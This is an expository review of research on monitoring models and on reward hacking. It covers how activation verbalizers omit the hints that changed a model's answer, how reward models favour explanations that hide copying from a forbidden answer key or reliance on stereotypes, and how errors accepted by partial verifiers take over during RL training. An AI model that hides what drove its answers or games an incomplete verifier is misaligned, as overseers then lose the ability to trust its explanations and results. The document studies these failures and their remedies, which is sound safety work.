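Anyone using these descriptions to monitor a model needs to tell a true account from a false one that sounds similar. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in October, tests whether the descriptions make this possible, using 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model writes a short true account of some aspect of each conversation, then writes up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model reads only the description of one activation and picks the account that the description supports.

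The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so the paper repeats the test with a description from another conversation and calculates

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the score with the wrong description. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of only 12%. For Gemma the gain was about 25%. Reading the conversation itself gave almost 100%, partly because the researcher had kept only rivals that a judge with access to the conversation rejected.

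The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from. Those for Qwen scored 0.857 when the rivals were accounts of other conversations. This fits the claim that reconstruction rewards identification, but the verbalizer may not be the only cause of the poor scores against close rivals. A linear probe on the same activation also did poorly against them, so a single activation near the end of a conversation may not contain the details in an easily readable form.

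In a second test, the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, and a run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A probe could partly distinguish answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 on two question sets for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. The test used activations from only one position, just before the answer, so descriptions of activations at other positions might have mentioned it.

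Other work from October gives a more favourable picture of what the descriptions convey. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and asked released verbalizers to describe the result. At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbalizers were evidently responding to the vector, but naming one prominent concept is easier than getting every detail of a conversation right.

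### Rewarding true claims as well

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tests whether descriptions can provide information that a model does not give when asked. Qwen3-8B estimated an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the document. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, could infer much more from the document alone, so the activations were not the only source of this information.

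Every measure improved during the first 100 of 500 steps of training on reconstruction. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at conveying the book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the vector.

Performance on their own test of hints also stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done without a hint. The probe results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma are evidence against this as a general explanation, but those experiments used different models, hints and positions.

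To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the preceding text and with four continuations written by the model, then gives it a score s from 1 to 9. The total reward is

r + β(s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge's score accounts for about half of the variation in reward. When they used it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. It described a list of music genres as "Music listing involving release or artist context", for example. When they added it only for a final 50 steps, claims about the text became substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer, although they mentioned artificially injected concepts less often.

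This result is better than the one Dingeto got from rewarding truth on Pythia, perhaps because Qwen3-8B's activations contain more that a verbalizer can state correctly. But the judge can check only claims about what the text says and how it might continue. It is told to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so a verbalizer can still invent a motive without losing any of this reward.

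## When the judge can be satisfied by a false explanation

A judge that cannot check a claim about a model's motives will accept an invented one. The rewards in earlier cases had related weaknesses. Trivial answers scored well on factuality, and false words helped to rebuild an activation. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov studied the judge's weakness in ordinary preference training, where a reward model usually scores responses in place of people. The reward model reads only the prompt and the response, so it can assess whether an explanation sounds right but not whether it describes how the model got its answer.

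### A forbidden answer key

Ferreira and colleagues built two tests in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra question. The prompt includes three problems, two worked solutions (one of them to the question being asked), and an instruction not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentions someone's profession, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

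The instruction led a reward model with 27 billion parameters to penalize honesty. Without it, the model scored right answers to the algebra questions highly whether or not the response admitted using the solutions. When the instruction was included, admitting this lowered the score, but right answers that didn't mention the solutions still scored highly.

To find out whether a cue mattered, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with "person", and ran the model again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present and the explanation did not acknowledge the cue. Another language model decided whether each explanation acknowledged the cue. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time on Math Book but only 79% on BiasQA, where it tended to find acknowledgments that weren't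 there. The BiasQA results may therefore undercount misleading explanations.

One of the two uses of the reward model on Llama-3.1-8B was to sample sixteen responses and keep the highest-scoring one. On BiasQA, this raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the prompt named the profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The profession's influence, measured as the gap between the two, therefore nearly tripled from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while the share of responses that acknowledged a stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

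The Math Book result is less clear evidence that hidden copying increased. With the solution, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But selection also raised accuracy without the solution, from 56.4% to 78.6%, so the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly.

The other use was preference training (DPO), with the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses as each pair.

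### Telling the judge what changed the answer

The remedy is to give the reward model a causal attribution, here the result of a rerun without the cue. If the answer changes in the rerun, a program adds a disclaimer to the response before the reward model reads it. For Math Book, the disclaimer is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model already penalises such admissions, so it needs no further training.

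The broad version adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ. The strict version adds it only when the model gives the answer the cue favours and the rerun doesn't, so this version requires knowing which answer that is.

These are the shares of misleading explanations after preference training, with greedy decoding:

| Input to the reward model | Math Book, 8B reward model | Math Book, 27B reward model | BiasQA, 8B reward model | BiasQA, 27B reward model |
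|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Response only | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Response and broad disclaimer | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Response and strict disclaimer | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

Ordinary preference training clearly made explanations more misleading on BiasQA with the larger reward model, but not with the smaller one. The disclaimers roughly halved the problem on BiasQA but had little effect on Math Book. When the researchers instead took the majority answer from sixteen samples, the Math Book figures rose from 27.2% before training to above 31% in every case afterward, with or without disclaimers.

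The disclaimer mainly discourages the model from relying on the cue. It does not directly reward honesty, because the program adds it whether or not the response already admits using the cue, and a response can lose reward either way. With the larger reward model on BiasQA, the disclaimers cut the profession's effect on the stereotype rate from 17.6 points to about 9.5, while the share of responses with an acknowledgment rose from 25.8% to about 30%.

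### When the attribution is wrong

The attribution depends on a single sampled rerun, which can mislead. Suppose a model would solve a problem 60% of the time without the solution. The rerun then fails 40% of the time, so a right answer has a 40% chance of getting a disclaimer whether the model worked it out or copied it. The disclaimer is false if the model worked out the answer, and copying goes unnoticed 60% of the time.

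The rerun can show that a cue matters for a question, but not whether a particular response used it. More reruns would measure the cue's effect more precisely but would not remove this limit. On hard problems, nearly every right answer would get a disclaimer, including any the model had worked out itself.

The broad version makes further mistakes because it also reacts to random changes between two wrong answers. With the larger reward model and the best of sixteen responses, it removed 9% of the accuracy advantage gained from the Math Book solution, while the strict version removed 41%. On BiasQA, it removed 32% of the profession's effect, compared with 71% for the strict version. After preference training, though, the two versions did about equally well on BiasQA, perhaps because it has only two possible answers, which leaves less room for irrelevant changes.

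Ferreira and colleagues also tested an uninformative attribution by adding the disclaimer to every response. This was largely ineffective, so the benefit came from knowing which responses to mark. The method only works if someone identifies the cue in advance and removes it cleanly. If the model relied on something else in the prompt, the rerun would not reveal it.

### How accepted errors take over

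Giving the judge more information helps if training would otherwise favour false explanations over true ones that earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues studied when training favours the false ones, using a verifier that checks only part of an output.

In the task, each prompt gives a rule for replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits. Suppose 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12. The input 122112 should become 21 12 12 21 21 12, but the verifier checks only the final 12. The prompt also contains a hint, such as 12 12 21 21 12 12, in which the last pair is right and some of the others are wrong. Copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the task.

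After fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the small model Qwen2-0.5B gave correct answers 30.5% of the time and wrong answers that the judge accepted 39.1% of the time. Twenty rounds of GRPO raised the judge's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell to 2.2%.

A simpler case shows how equal rewards can lead to unequal results. Suppose a model can write only three outputs: a correct one with probability p_G, an accepted error with probability p_H, and a rejected one. Each output has its own softmax score. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate p = p_G + p_H, then

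rate of change of log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Whichever accepted output is already more common therefore gains on the other. Starting near the proportions in the experiment, training proceeds as follows:

| Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 87% | 35% | 52% |
| 98% | 30% | 68% |
| 99% | 27% | 72% |

Correctness rises at first because both accepted outputs gain probability from the rejected one, then falls while the reward continues to improve. If the correct output had started at 40% and the accepted error at 30%, the last two columns would be reversed, and training with the same verifier would have favoured the correct output.

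The reward is the same for the two accepted outputs. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) notes that the best solution under a KL penalty keeps the original ratio between equally rewarded outputs. In this example, about 42% of outputs would then be correct at 99% acceptance. The shift towards errors comes from the gradient steps taken during training.

For models in general, Moya and colleagues prove that the share of errors among accepted outputs, q = p_H / p, grows exactly when

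(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probability of writing a correct output, an accepted error and a rejected output. The first term is positive when training towards correct outputs and away from rejected ones raises the log-probability of errors more than that of correct outputs. For example, if the judge rejects hesitant explanations and false explanations tend to sound more confident than true ones, learning to sound confident will help the false ones more. The second term is never negative, and for fixed gradients it grows with the share of errors, so errors that are already common tend to reinforce themselves. In the three-output example the condition reduces to 2q − 1 > 0, so errors must make up more than half of the accepted outputs.

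Correctness falls only when the shift towards errors outweighs the gain from higher acceptance, so the share of errors can grow without correctness falling, as the second row of the table shows. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct output, and it describes only the current moment in training.

Errors can also spread between prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication questions with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one question, training reduced this to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the share averaged 16% but varied widely between runs. A higher learning rate made this shared error far more common in all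 ten runs. Copying the hint in the digit task also works on every prompt, which may help explain why it took over so completely.

In the multiplication task, two repairs removed equally many verifier errors but led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Counting errors is therefore not enough to decide which flaws to fix, and the priority should be false statements that the model already makes across many prompts.

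### What an audit can correct

An audit determines whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the gradient of p_H, the probability of an accepted error. They remove the part of this gradient that would change the acceptance rate, then subtract a multiple of the rest from each update. If acceptance grows as before and accepted errors become less likely, accepted correct outputs must become more likely.

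A program needs to audit only some of the accepted outputs. If it audits a random quarter of them, it counts each error it finds as four. With 40 errors among 70 accepted outputs, it would find about 10 and estimate a total of about 40. This estimate is right on average, but it becomes noisy when audits are rare.

On the digit task, auditing every accepted output gave 97.2% correctness and took about 293 audits per run. Auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2% with 72 audits. A simpler correction that did not protect the acceptance rate improved more slowly at first but ended with similar results.

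Audits can't correct errors in outputs that could never be selected for audit, unless those errors resemble ones the audits do find. They also can't correct mistakes the auditor makes consistently. The prompt in this experiment asked the model to write out each replacement before the final string of digits, but even the full audit checked only the final string, so a model could pass with false intermediate steps.

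### Matching the remedy to the weakness

A verifier may be noisy, blind to part of the text, or missing information it needs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares noisy and blind verifiers on explanations whose correctness a program can compute exactly. The explanations concern rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the type of tool and the user's role. The program scores each explanation against the features that mattered for the decision, and the score falls if the explanation leaves out relevant features or cites irrelevant ones.

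They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this checker and against deliberately weakened versions. Two scores in one cell come from separate runs:

| Verifier used in training | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.73 |
| Exact checker | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 |
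| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |

Noise made learning less effective, and at a 15% error rate the model ended up worse than it started. Earlier studies found that similar error rates did little harm when the verifier gave only one verdict per answer. Here the reader reads ten features per explanation, so a 15% error rate on each feature puts at least one error in about 80% of explanations. The usual remedy is to take the majority of several readings. Three readings cut the error rate from 15% to 6% if the errors are independent, but repetition doesn't help if the reader makes the same mistake each time.

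With the verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons, 137 of the 150 training steps had no reward differences to learn from, because nearly every output stated the right decision. The verifier that checked only for enough features did not penalize padding with irrelevant ones. In one run it gave the trained model an average score of 0.94 when the true score was 0.67. One of the model's explanations cited eight features when only three mattered. The same damage appeared in ten further runs with different software, but it was much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 points compared with about 0.2 in the original runs.

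If a verifier ignores part of an explanation, the remedy is to check that part too, for example by penalising irrelevant features or checking all six pairs of digits. If that is impractical for every output, developers can audit a sample. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training by giving it pairs of explanations of known quality and counting how often it ranks the worse one higher. A language model that read the cited features did well on this test, and training with it gave a true score of 0.87, about as high as with the exact checker.

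The Math Book reward model has a different problem because the text of a response doesn't show whether the model that wrote it worked out the answer or copied it. The response can contain a complete, correct derivation in either case, so scoring it repeatedly or reading it more closely would not help. The judge needs evidence from outside the response, such as a rerun without the cue.

A simple test can identify each weakness:

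| Weakness | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Score the same explanation several times and see whether the score varies | Average several independent verdicts |
| Blindness to part of the text | Make one claim false and see whether the score stays the same | Check that kind of claim, or audit a sample |
| Missing information | Find two cases in which the judge receives identical input but the explanation is true in only one | Supply evidence that distinguishes the cases |

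Better training records do not supply the missing evidence. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete log of prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients can be identical whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. An audit helps only if the auditor knows something the judge does not. A person who read only the Math Book response would probably approve the copied answer too.
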